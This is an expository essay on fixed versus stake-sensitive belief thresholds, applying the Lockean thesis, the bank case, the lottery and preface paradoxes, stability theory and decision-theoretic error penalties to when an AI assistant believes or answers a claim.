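# Fixed and stake-sensitive belief thresholds for AI systems

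## Belief, credence and stakes

A belief threshold is the level of confidence at which someone counts as believing a claim, or at which believing it becomes reasonable. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, have long disagreed about this level. Some think it is the same on every occasion, and others think it is higher when being wrong would have worse consequences. The same question now arises for AI systems, especially language models, which answer both trivial and serious questions and can attach a degree of confidence to their answers.

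Suppose an AI assistant is 93% confident that a cough medicine contains no aspirin. In one conversation, the user is writing a pub quiz. In another, the user has a severe aspirin allergy and is about to take a dose. The assistant has the same information and the same confidence both times. A mistake would lead to an argument with a contestant in the first case, but could put the user in hospital in the second. Does the assistant believe, in both conversations, that the medicine contains no aspirin? Philosophers considering this question about a person would split between "yes, both times" and "yes for the quiz, no for the allergy". A few would answer "no, both times", because they think 93% confidence is never enough for belief.

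### Confidence and belief

The 93% is a credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition (a claim that can be true or false) on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is also reporting a credence. Outright belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a proposition to be true, as when a neighbour says "it's going to rain".

The simplest way to connect belief and credence is the Lockean thesis, which says that one should believe a proposition exactly when one's credence in it is high enough. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) formalizes the thesis, following the philosopher Richard Foley. An agent's beliefs are the set {φ : P(φ) ≥ t}, where P(φ) is the agent's credence in the proposition φ and t is the threshold. The assistant's claim about aspirin is in the set if t is 0.9 but not if t is 0.95.

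As Dorst points out in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, that formula leaves two things open. One is how to read the "should". On a metaphysical reading, belief simply is high credence, so nobody could have a credence above the threshold and lack the belief. On a normative reading, belief and credence are separate attitudes that ought to go together, so a person could be 99% sure of something and fail to believe it, but would be at fault. The choice matters for finding out what an AI system believes. If belief is high credence, it is enough to measure the credence and know the threshold. If belief is a separate attitude, one has to look for it separately, and comparing it with the credence shows only whether the system believes as it should.

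The other open point is "high enough". This could mean a fixed cut-off, the same number in every situation, or a number that varies. Among the thresholds that vary, the ones that matter here are stake-sensitive: they rise or fall with the cost of error in the situation. Dorst counts every combination as a version of the Lockean thesis. Take 0.9 as the fixed cut-off, and suppose that a stake-sensitive threshold stands at 0.9 for the quiz and at 0.99 for the allergy. The four combinations then give these verdicts on the assistant at 93%:

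| | Fixed cut-off | Stake-sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What belief is | It believes the claim in both conversations | It believes the claim for the quiz and does not for the allergy |
| When belief is rational | It ought to believe the claim in both, whether or not it does | It ought to believe the claim for the quiz and ought not to for the allergy |

The view in the upper right-hand cell is called pragmatic credal reductivism. Ross and Schroeder (2011) coined the name in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, where they argue against the view.

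Everyday speech gives the Lockean thesis some support. Dorst observes that "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is" sounds like a contradiction. A professor who knows only that 90% of students get good grades in a class will happily tell a new student "I think you'll find it manageable". People do seem to move from a high enough probability to a plain "I think so" without further ado. (Lottery tickets are the standard counterexample: many people who are all but certain that a ticket will lose still balk at believing outright that it will.)

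Not everyone accepts that belief and credence are distinct attitudes. Schroeder (2017) surveys the options in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, citing Richard Jeffrey for the view that rational people have only credences, and Gilbert Harman for the view that only outright beliefs are psychologically real. Others reduce belief to credence or credence to belief. Schroeder is a dualist who accepts both as real and reduces neither to the other. If Jeffrey is right, the only answer to the question about the assistant is "it is 93% confident", and a dispute over thresholds can only be about when to speak or act.

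*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to apply the Lockean thesis to language models. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, sorts statements into beliefs, disbeliefs and suspended judgments. The model's threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements sorted as beliefs. Each model gets one threshold, which does not depend on how bad an error would be.

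### The bank case

The best-known argument for taking stakes into account begins with a story about a bank, which Keith DeRose first published in 1992. In Schroeder's version, Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon with paychecks to deposit, and see long queues inside the bank. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday morning a few weeks earlier, and says that it will be open tomorrow, so they can come back then. In the low-stakes case, the couple have no bills coming up. In the high-stakes case, a mortgage payment is due on Sunday, their account is nearly empty, and they are close to losing the house. In both cases, Hannah has the same memory and says the same words, and the bank does open on Saturday.

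Baumann, in *What's a(t) stake?*, sets out the outcomes for DeRose's original pair of cases, in which an important cheque will bounce if the money arrives late:

| | Bank open on Saturday | Bank closed on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Come back on Saturday, low stakes | Fine | Annoying |
| Come back on Saturday, high stakes | Fine | Disastrous |
| Queue on Friday, in either case | Mildly annoying | Mildly annoying |

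The only outcome that differs between the cases is what happens if Hannah relies on the bank being open and finds it closed. The story suggests that it is reasonable for her to believe the bank will be open when little is at stake, but unreasonable when she could lose her house. The threat of foreclosure is not evidence about the bank's opening hours. So if this judgment is right, whether her belief is reasonable depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on her evidence.

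The argument works only if Hannah's confidence stays the same. If worry about the mortgage had lowered it, a fixed threshold would explain the case, since her credence would have fallen below it. In DeRose's original, the driver remains as confident as before while moving from "I know it'll be open" to "Well, no". Schroeder took the talk of knowing out of his own version because a change in what people say they know may come from a shift in how strictly they are using the word "know" in that conversation, without any change in what they believe.

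The philosophers are confident in the intuition, but the evidence on how widely people share it is mixed. *Practical Interests, Relevant Alternatives, and Knowledge Attributions* reports experiments in which raising the stakes affected how confident people were in attributing knowledge but did not lead most of them to deny it. Other experimenters have reported the shift to denial that the argument needs. Because these results conflict, the bank case is more useful for explaining the dispute than for resolving it.

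Baumann distinguishes what is at stake in an event from what is at stake in acting on a claim. A homeowner in the path of a tornado may have a lot at stake in the event but nothing to decide. The bank case concerns the stakes in acting on a claim, which Baumann measures as the difference in value between acting on the claim when it is true and acting on it when it is false, multiplied by the probability that it is false. A threshold rule is cleaner if it leaves out the probability and defines stakes as that difference in value alone. Otherwise the assistant's 7% doubt would count twice, once in its credence and again in the threshold that the credence has to meet.

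### Pragmatic encroachment

Pragmatic encroachment is the claim that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows or justifiably believes something, even when the evidence stays the same. Fantl and McGrath define it more broadly in *Pragmatic encroachment*, to cover any epistemic status, such as being known, being justified, or being good enough to serve as a reason for believing something else. Purism is the opposing view that only factors bearing on truth, such as evidence and reliability, can determine whether a belief has such a status.

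Most defenders of encroachment don't extend it to credences. Schroeder gives a reason that fits the assistant well. In a decision, credences only weight the possible outcomes. When an outcome gets worse, this weighting already makes caution more attractive, so the credence doesn't have to change. The danger to the allergic user therefore changes what follows from the assistant's 93% credence without giving the assistant a reason to revise it.

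Besides the intuition about the bank, there is a more theoretical argument based on the link between knowledge and action. Its main premise, which Ross and Schroeder call the Knowledge Action Principle, is that a person does not know a claim is true if they could not rationally act as if it were. In the high-stakes case, Hannah could not rationally drive home as if the bank were sure to open, so by this principle she does not know that it will. In the low-stakes case, nothing prevents her from knowing it. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so whether she knows depends partly on the stakes.

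Everyday talk lends the principle some plausibility. Gao, in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, gives the example of a woman on her way to a restaurant who defends her choice of route by saying that she knew it was the shortest. *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology* likewise appeals to the way people cite knowledge to defend or criticise actions. A purist has to explain this habit another way. Still, the argument depends on an inference from what someone may do to what they know, and a critic can reject that inference while accepting everything the argument implies about Hannah's behaviour.

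### Believing, saying and doing

Stakes might affect what a person believes, what she says, or what she does. A second story, from Ross and Schroeder, shows how easy it is to confuse the three. A woman has three sandwiches on a refrigerator shelf. A friend has told her that the left one is peanut butter, the middle one is tuna, and the right one is almond butter, but she can identify only the tuna by sight. She tells a guest without allergies that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, and offers it. She gives the tuna to a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, although he would slightly prefer almond butter.

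She now acts differently and holds back a statement that she made freely to the other guest, but neither change shows that she has stopped believing her friend. She may still think that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter, but be unwilling to risk her nephew's life on being right.

Statements are poor evidence of belief because people's willingness to say a sentence may depend as much on what it would convey in the conversation as on whether it is true. The philosopher Rysiew uses this point in the debate over the word "know" to argue that we cannot infer a sentence's truth directly from people's willingness to say it. For example, someone who believes the bank will be open might not say so to a friend whose house depends on it, because the friend would take it as a guarantee.

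Action is not a reliable guide to belief or knowledge either. Boyd, in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, objects that the usual argument for encroachment conflates the judgment that Hannah ought to go in and check with the judgment that she does not know. Ross and Schroeder, who are much friendlier to encroachment, also separate action from belief. In their example, a man called Renzo must return a DVD before the shop closes. The express train costs $3 and gets him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, which would mean a $5 fine. Renzo also allows for a 0.0001 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to pay twice. His expected cost is $4.5002 by Broadway and $3.0003 by express, so he takes the express. He would have made the same choice if he had assumed the scanner would work, so he acts as if it will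 accept his ticket, even though his reasoning never assumes that it will.

Conversely, someone can take a claim as true for a purpose without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. In a 1953 passage quoted in the chapter *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Richard Rudner argued that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A purist about belief can agree with Rudner, because his claim concerns acceptance rather than belief.

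The assistant's case has the same structure. Suppose it tells the quiz writer "there's no aspirin in it" but tells the allergic user to read the label or ask a pharmacist. Its threshold for belief may have risen for the allergic user, so that it no longer believes the claim. It may still believe the claim but have a higher threshold for asserting it. Or it may have weighed the harms and chosen the safest action without using a threshold for belief. The two replies fit all three accounts, so a cautious reply to a high-stakes question is not by itself evidence for a stake-sensitive belief threshold.

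### Why anyone attributes beliefs to AI systems

The main reason to speak of an AI system's beliefs at all, despite the questions this raises, is that it helps to predict what the system will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models it could, with scores between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept these results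 and still deny that the number is a belief.

Judgments of honesty also depend on belief. To lie is to state what one believes to be false, so identifying a system's lie requires some view of what the system believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider it difficult at best to attribute beliefs to AI systems, and warn that there may be no determinate answer about what current language models believe. They also worry that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what the model believes, so that its false statement is honest.

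Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, apply pragmatic encroachment to machines. They imagine a diagnostic program that gives one patient a 75% chance of having flu and another a 75% chance of having prostate cancer. A review of symptoms is enough for the flu, but for the cancer they would have the program call for more evidence, such as a scan and then a biopsy, before it holds its conclusion with the confidence that the stakes require. They write that if current systems lack the kind of agency that believers need, one can speak of "belief-like states" instead and lose little. The question about the assistant still arises for belief-like states, but it depends on the 93%, and it is also doubtful whether a language model has any such number of its own.

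## What a fixed cut-off does and where it fails

Suppose for now that the assistant does have a credence of 0.93 in a claim. Under a fixed cut-off, whether it believes the claim depends only on how 0.93 compares with the cut-off. Richard Foley, who named the Lockean thesis in 1992, derived its normative reading from its metaphysical one. He reasoned that if believing a claim is just having enough confidence in it, then believing it is rational exactly when that much confidence is rational. The fixed number is an addition to Foley's thesis.

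### What a single number offers

A fixed cut-off is appealing partly because it saves work. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, quotes Richard Holton's argument that people who reason only with credences have to store one for every claim and combine them by the rules of probability. Someone with outright beliefs can discard the claims she doesn't believe and reason from the rest. A commuter who believes her train leaves at 8:10 plans her morning around 8:10, without accounting for a 3% chance of a new timetable at every later step.

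A shared cut-off also makes reports comparable. If two systems both use 0.9, "I believe it" means the same from either of them. If their credences are calibrated, so that claims they hold at 90% are true 90% of the time, at least nine in ten of their beliefs will be true over the long run. If the threshold moved with the stakes, a listener would also have to know what the system took to be at stake to interpret the report.

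With a fixed cut-off, a change in the stakes alone doesn't change what someone believes. Under a stake-sensitive threshold, Hannah could stop believing that the bank opens on Saturday when she remembers the mortgage, then believe it again when a relative offers to cover the payment, even though she has learned nothing about the bank's opening hours.

A fixed cut-off of 0.9 loses detail because it turns credences of 0.91 and 0.9999 alike into "believes it". *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief* (Wheeler, 2014) attributes to Richard Jeffrey the complaint that this throws away perfectly good information. One answer, which Wheeler takes from Scott Sturgeon, is that people seldom have an exact number to throw away. Someone who draws several samples of 100 balls from an urn, and always finds between 80 and 90 red ones, can conclude that the urn is roughly 80 to 90% red but has no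 single figure to report. If her confidence in some claim is just "somewhere above 0.9", calling it a belief loses little. This answer is weaker for software, which can store a decimal as easily as a yes. A better argument for a cut-off in software is that people have to read the reports, and that at some point the system must either answer or not.

### The lottery paradox

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If the cut-off for belief is 0.99, someone who knows how the lottery works believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. She is also certain that one ticket will win, so her 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true. Henry Kyburg published this paradox in 1961.

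The problem gets worse if we add a rule that most people follow without thinking: anyone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B". Logicians call this closure under conjunction. By this rule, she ought to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, which she knows to be false. The cut-off and the rule already conflict at only eleven tickets. Her credence that the first k tickets all lose is 1 − k/1,000, which is 0.990 for ten tickets and 0.989 for eleven. So she believes that the first ten will lose and that the eleventh will lose, but she does not believe that the first eleven will lose.

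Raising the cut-off does not help, because a bigger lottery brings the problem back. For any cut-off t below 1, a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets puts every "this ticket loses" at or above t. A hundred tickets are enough for a cut-off of 0.99, and a million for 0.999999. (A threshold that rises with the stakes faces the same arithmetic wherever it stops short of 1.)

It is also unclear whether a person should believe that any particular lottery ticket will lose. Wheeler compares lottery ticket number 591 with table leg number 591, which a carpenter has measured at 71 cm, give or take 0.03 cm. Suppose the ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and the leg's true length has the same chance of lying outside that range. Most people would suspend judgment about the ticket but simply believe the measurement. A fixed cut-off cannot separate the two, since the credence is 0.999 in both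 cases.

Dana Nelkin argues that a high statistical probability is never enough by itself to entitle someone to a belief, which would explain the reluctance about the ticket. But the table leg is a problem for this explanation, because confidence in the measurement may also rest on a known error rate. Wheeler instead appeals to risk and reward. A ticket costs $1 and the prize is $990, so an owner who throws hers away before the draw gains almost nothing if it is a loser and forfeits $990 if it is the winner. Someone who relies on the measurement can build the table and risks only a wobble. A defender of the fixed cut-off can reply that this explains what people do rather than what they believe, since the owner may well believe her ticket will lose and still keep it.

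### The preface paradox

David Makinson's 1965 paradox of the preface makes it difficult to treat lotteries as an artificial exception. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. In the preface, she apologises for the errors that no doubt remain. Both seem sensible, but if she is right about the errors, at least one of the claims she believes is false.

Suppose the book contains 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With a cut-off of 0.99, she believes every claim even though the book probably contains a mistake. She does not believe outright that it contains one, because her credence in that is only about 0.63. Once the book reaches 459 claims, the probability of at least one error passes 0.99, and she believes each claim while also believing that they are not all true.

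All 100 of her claims could be true, whereas in a lottery one ticket is guaranteed to win. Anyone who holds many well-supported opinions is in the same position as her, and so is an AI assistant that writes a report containing 100 claims, each with a probability of 0.99.

With a cut-off of 0.99, two claims can each meet the cut-off while their conjunction falls below it. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that both are true is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. The problem can also arise when the claims are not independent. The probability of "A and B" is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), so for two claims at 0.99 it lies between 0.98 and 0.99. It reaches the cut-off only if the claims are practically certain to be both true or both false.

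A cut-off of 1 would end both paradoxes, since a conjunction of certainties is itself certain, but it would also rule out most beliefs. The assistant would not believe that the medicine is free of aspirin, Hannah would not believe that the bank will be open, and the author would believe nothing in her own book. If they did reach a credence of 1, no evidence could lower it under the standard rule for revising credences. Certainty also implies a willingness to bet at any odds, which ordinary belief does not. Wheeler points out that people act as if a fair coin will not land heads 50 times in a row, but that practically nobody would stake $1.126 quadrillion against a dollar on it.

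### Letting beliefs fail to add up

Foley and David Christensen keep the cut-off and give up closure under conjunction. Their best example is the author of the book. To satisfy closure, she has to either stop believing some claim that is 99% likely to be true or start believing that the book is free of errors, which is 63% likely to be false. Neither change seems to improve her beliefs. Christensen holds that logic constrains how a person's credences fit together, and that outright beliefs need not meet a separate consistency requirement.

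A fixed cut-off allows some contradictory sets of beliefs, but it still imposes some consistency. If one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first, so it also clears the cut-off. The probability that at least one of k beliefs is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, so the probability that all k are true is at least 1 − k(1 − t). At a cut-off of 0.99, this bound is above zero for up to 99 beliefs, so a set of that size or smaller can't be contradictory. The preface paradox therefore doesn't justify a contradiction among only a few claims, such as three sentences of a witness's testimony.

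Short arguments also still work under a fixed cut-off, provided their premises are far enough above it. With a cut-off of 0.99, three premises at 0.999 give a conclusion of at least 0.997. *Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* (2021) supports the claim that beliefs under a fixed cut-off still have some order by identifying exactly which sets of beliefs satisfy the Lockean thesis, once using the bets that go with full belief and once using a system for scoring beliefs on accuracy.

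*The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* uses versions of both paradoxes to infer a model of a person's degrees of confidence from what she believes. For example, if she believes that a given ticket will lose in a fair lottery of 100 tickets but suspends judgment in a lottery of 50, her threshold must be above 0.98 and no higher than 0.99.

Even so, giving up the rule that someone who believes two claims should also believe their conjunction takes away much of what made outright belief attractive. Holton's believer could forget her credences and reason from what she believed. Without the rule, she has to remember how far above the cut-off each premise was, or she won't know when a long argument has become too weak to trust. The commuter can safely ignore credences in a plan that rests on three beliefs, but an engineer whose design rests on 200 needs them.

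### Keeping conjunction by requiring stability

Staffel (2016) lists three assumptions that, until recently, no theory seemed able to combine: beliefs should be consistent, credences should obey the laws of probability, and the Lockean thesis is true. The stability theory, which its main exponent Hannes Leitgeb set out in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), combines them. For Leitgeb, belief requires a credence that is high and stays high when new evidence arrives.

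In the simplest version, a proposition X is stable if P(X | Y) > ½ for every proposition Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. P(X | Y) is the credence that the person would have in X after learning Y. So if X is stable, her credence in it would stay above a half whatever she learned, unless what she learned ruled X out. Her beliefs consist of one stable proposition and everything that follows from it, and her threshold is the probability of that proposition. Any conjunction of her beliefs also follows from that proposition, so closure holds.

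Two parcels show how this works. The recipient gives these credences to the possible days of delivery:

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel A | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Parcel B | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Her credence in "Tuesday or Wednesday" is 0.91 for both parcels. The worst news compatible with that proposition is that Tuesday has passed without a delivery. For parcel A, this news lowers her credence to 0.20/0.29, or about 0.69, so the proposition is stable. For parcel B, it lowers her credence to 0.07/0.16, or about 0.44, so the proposition isn't stable.

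A fixed cut-off of 0.9 causes no trouble with parcel A. With parcel B, she believes that the parcel will come on Tuesday or Wednesday (0.91) and that it will not come on Wednesday (0.93), but she does not believe that it will come on Tuesday (0.84). The stability theory avoids this by ruling out 0.9 as a threshold for parcel B. It allows 0.84, at which she believes "Tuesday"; 0.97, at which she believes only "not Friday"; or 1.

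So the theory keeps the conjunction rule by giving up the fixed cut-off. The threshold depends on how a person's credences are spread over the possibilities, and often several thresholds work. Staffel notes that Arló-Costa and Pedersen's version of the theory uses the one set by the strongest stable proposition, while Leitgeb's later papers leave the choice open.

The threshold also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities, as Leitgeb emphasises. If she distinguishes all 1,000 outcomes of the lottery, the only stable proposition is that some ticket will win, so she has no belief about any particular ticket. If she distinguishes only "591 wins" from "591 loses", then "591 loses" is stable at 0.999, and she believes it. Some philosophers hold that it is always irrational to believe outright that a ticket will lose. The stability theory rules out that belief under the fine division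 but allows it under the coarse one.

The result is worse for the book. Suppose the author distinguishes every combination of true and false claims. With 68 independent claims at 0.99, "they are all true" has a probability of 0.505 and is stable, so she may believe the whole book on little better than even odds. With one more claim, the probability drops just below a half. The strongest thing she may believe is then that at least two of the 69 claims are true, so she believes no particular claim. She can avoid this by dividing the possibilities more coarsely, say by considering one claim at a time. But then she believes each claim without believing their conjunction, which is the position Foley and Christensen started from.

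### A simulation of competing thresholds

We can judge a belief rule by its consistency and by how well people would do if they followed it. Huang simulated doctors who must diagnose a patient before it is too late and who start treatment as soon as they believe a diagnosis.

In Huang's trials, there were between 5 and 15 possible diseases. At each of up to 100 time steps, a doctor received one test result and updated her credences, while the patients' risk of death rose. The right treatment divided that risk by between 1.5 and 2.5, and the wrong one moved it halfway to 100%. The stakes were the number of patients with the same disease, from one to five, and a doctor's score was the number of patients expected to survive. Huang ran 3,000 trials for each type of doctor at each level of difficulty.

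The four main types differed in two ways. Some considered every disease and others only a few of the likeliest, and within each group some ignored the stakes while others responded to them:

- Doctors with a fixed cut-off who considered every disease treated once their credence passed 0.9.
- Stake-sensitive doctors who considered every disease had a threshold of 0.9 + 0.1 × φ × f. Here φ measures how sensitive the doctor is and averages 0.5, and f runs from −1 for one patient to 1 for five, so a typical threshold rose from 0.85 to 0.95.
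- Doctors with a fixed cut-off who considered only a few diseases kept the four likeliest and used 0.9.
- Stake-sensitive doctors who considered only a few diseases also used 0.9, but kept between two and six diseases, and more of them when the stakes were higher.

The four types scored about the same on average across all the problems, and none was best on every problem. When there were many possible diseases, doctors who considered only a few did considerably better because they decided sooner. On these hard problems, responding to the stakes helped when there was one patient and hurt when there were five. Doctors whose threshold rose with the stakes were more accurate in the high-stakes cases they managed to diagnose, but they ran out of time so often that their overall accuracy fell.

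Huang also tried a lenient version of a cut-off of 1, which required certainty only relative to the few diseases the doctor was considering. Doctors using it did worst at every combination of stakes and difficulty. They never reached a diagnosis in 75% of trials, and in 97% of trials with five patients. Huang acknowledges that the setup put these doctors at a disadvantage, because test results of this kind rarely rule a disease out completely.

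Huang concludes that no simple threshold guides action well in all cases, and that a rule flexible enough to do so would no longer be simple. The relevant comparison for the dispute between fixed and stake-sensitive thresholds is between the two types of doctor who considered every disease, because only there did the threshold itself change. Having five patients instead of one multiplies the benefit of the right treatment, the harm of the wrong one and the harm of waiting by five, so the best moment to treat stays the same, and a doctor who waits longer because there are more patients is making a mistake. Wheeler argues on other grounds that the ratio of what one risks to what one stands to gain should matter, and that the total at stake should not. Huang allows that more caution could help if errors were penalized more heavily, and suggests that future work derive the stakes from the effects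 of treatment. Until someone runs that version, the simulation counts against raising the threshold whenever more is at stake, but not against setting it by the harm of error relative to the harm of delay.

### Why 0.95 and not 0.94?

The doctors in Huang's simulation used a cut-off of 0.9 because some number had to be chosen. Critics of the Lockean thesis object that every cut-off is arbitrary in this way. If 0.95 is enough for belief, it is hard to see why 0.94 is not, or why a person should gain a belief when her confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.95.

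Foley answers that the threshold is vague and that this is no defect. The everyday notion of belief is also vague, so an account that drew a sharp line would misdescribe it. Some men are tall even though nobody can state the height in millimetres at which a man becomes tall. Wheeler reports Sturgeon's suggestion that belief begins somewhere in the top 5 to 15% of the scale, which puts the threshold between 0.85 and 0.95. This is about the right amount of precision. The assistant's 93% confidence falls within that range, so it would be a borderline case of believing that the medicine contains no aspirin, equally for the quiz writer and the allergic user.

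Treating the threshold as vague works well for people, though it doesn't resolve the paradoxes, since the probability that a lottery ticket will lose, at 0.999, is well above the vague range. It helps less with machines, because a programmer who wants a system to answer only when it believes something has to choose an exact number. A system that answers at 0.95 and declines at 0.949 has no borderline cases. One remedy is to derive the number from how good true beliefs are and how bad false ones are, as accuracy arguments for the Lockean thesis do. Otherwise the programmer can only defend 0.95 the way one defends a speed limit of 50, on the grounds that drivers need a definite figure and 50 works as well as 49. But speed limits are lower outside schools, where a collision would be worse, so the comparison doesn't support using the same cut-off everywhere.

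## Deriving a threshold from the cost of error

An agent can be 80% confident in a claim but often has to commit to it fully or not at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a man wondering whether the ice on a lake will bear him. His confidence comes in degrees, but if he steps out and the ice breaks, he gets completely wet. When the options are to commit or to hold back, committing becomes the better choice at some level of confidence.

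That level depends on three values. Let c be the value of committing and being right, w the value of committing and being wrong, and r the value of holding back. For the assistant, committing means answering, and holding back means saying "I don't know". If its credence is p, committing has an expected value of

pc + (1 − p)w = w + p(c − w).

Holding back is worth r, so committing is better when w + p(c − w) > r. Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by c − w, which is positive because being right is worth more than being wrong, gives the rule:

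**commit when p > (r − w)/(c − w).**

If the two sides are equal, committing and holding back are equally good. The threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1 as long as holding back is worse than being right and better than being wrong.

Hannah's choice at the bank shows how the rule works. Suppose finding the bank open on Saturday is worth 0 and queueing on Friday is worth −1. In the low-stakes case, finding the bank closed is worth −2, so she should come back on Saturday if her credence that it will be open is above (−1 + 2)/(0 + 2), or 0.5. If finding it closed means losing the house, worth −1,000, the threshold rises to 0.999. The threshold also depends on how bad it is to hold back. If the house is still at risk but queueing would make her miss her sister's wedding, worth −100, the threshold falls to 0.9, even though more is now at stake.

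The threshold depends only on how much worse an error is than holding back (r − w) and how much better a right answer is than holding back (c − r). It equals the first difference divided by the sum of the two, so multiplying all the values by the same number leaves it unchanged, as when Huang's simulated doctors had five patients instead of one. The formula assumes that holding back is worth the same whether the claim is true or false. Where it isn't, the first difference uses the value of holding back when the claim is false, and the second uses its value when the claim is true, but the threshold still depends only on their ratio.

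A convenient scale gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is the error penalty. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ). (Some experimenters now state scoring rules of this kind to language models.)

| Error penalty λ | Threshold λ/(1 + λ) | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |

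Inverting the formula gives the error penalty implied by a threshold t, which is t/(1 − t). A programmer who picks 0.95 is treating a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, whether or not she means to. At 0.94, the penalty is about 15.7. If she has some idea of how bad errors are, she can defend one threshold over the other.

### What fixed cut-offs lose

Suppose λ is 4 for the quiz writer and 49 for the allergic user. The thresholds are then 0.8 and 0.98, and the assistant's credence of 0.93 lies between them. Answering the quiz writer has an expected score of 0.93 − 0.07 × 4, or +0.65. Answering the allergic user has an expected score of 0.93 − 0.07 × 49, or −2.50. Over 100 such answers to the allergic user, the assistant would on average gain 93 points for right answers and lose 343 for the seven wrong ones.

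| Rule | Quiz (λ = 4) | Allergy (λ = 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.9 | Answers, +0.65 | Answers, −2.50 |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.99 | Abstains, 0 | Abstains, 0 |
| Threshold of λ/(1 + λ) | Answers, +0.65 | Abstains, 0 |

The lower threshold loses 2.50 points on the allergy question, and the higher one loses 0.65 on the quiz. Any other fixed threshold would lead to one of these same losses, because a credence of 0.93 would meet it in both conversations or in neither.

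The two losses differ in size because the expected score of answering equals (1 + λ)(p − t), where t is the correct threshold. At λ = 49, each hundredth by which the credence falls below t lowers the expected score by half a point, ten times as much as at λ = 4. That favours a strict cut-off for a system that can't distinguish the two kinds of conversation, though the mix of users matters as well. With four quiz writers for every allergic user, the 0.9 cut-off gains 2.60 points from the quiz writers and loses 2.50 on the allergic user, so it slightly outscores a system that always abstains, even though the whole loss falls on the allergic user.

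A cut-off can be too strict even for the allergy question. When λ is 49 and the credence is 0.985, answering is worth +0.25, but a system with a cut-off of 0.99 would not answer.

These calculations are reliable only if the assistant's credences are well calibrated. If claims that it holds at 0.98 are true only 95% of the time, answering at λ = 49 loses 1.5 points on average, although it should break even according to the formula.

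### Values of truth and practical costs

The values in the formula can be practical, like the lost quiz point and the allergic reaction in the example. They can also measure how good it is to believe something true and how bad it is to believe something false, regardless of the consequences. Dorst uses this second kind of value to argue for the Lockean thesis.

Let a true belief be worth T, a false belief F (a negative number), and having no belief 0. Adding a belief with credence p then changes expected accuracy by pT + (1 − p)F, which is positive exactly when p > −F/(T − F). This is the earlier formula with c = T, w = F and r = 0. If T is 1 and F is −2, the threshold is two-thirds.

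If an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, its beliefs maximise expected accuracy if and only if they include everything with a credence above −F/(T − F) and nothing with a credence below it. At exactly that threshold, believing and not believing are equally good. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, calls this general result the Easwaran–Dorst theorem, and Dorst credits Kenny Easwaran with proving it first. According to *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?*, Carl Hempel had already noticed that the threshold is 0.5 when the reward for a true belief equals the penalty for a false one.

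The theorem assumes that a belief's accuracy score depends only on whether the belief is true, and that total accuracy is the sum of these scores. The second assumption means that each claim can be evaluated separately. Someone can therefore maximise expected accuracy while believing of each lottery ticket that it will lose, but not believing that they all will.

Dorst also assumes that a false belief is worse than a true belief is good, and uses a fair coin to show why. If the two values were equal, believing both "heads" and "tails" would score as well as believing neither, and if truth counted for more, believing both would score better. When error counts for more, believing both scores worse than believing neither, and a fixed threshold for belief must be above one-half.

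With these values, Hannah's mortgage doesn't affect whether she should believe that the bank will open, and the allergy doesn't affect what the assistant should believe. The threshold changes only if the value of a true belief or a false one changes.

Dorst thinks they do change, though his main examples involve a change of question rather than of practical stakes. Steve has 480 tickets in a 1,000-ticket lottery, and 520 other people have one each. Dorst answers "Steve" when asked "Who do you think will win?", with a credence of 0.48, but "lose" when asked whether Steve will win or lose. He explains this by saying that the first question makes a wrong guess about the winner less bad. If F changes from −2 to −0.923, the threshold falls from two-thirds to just under 0.48.

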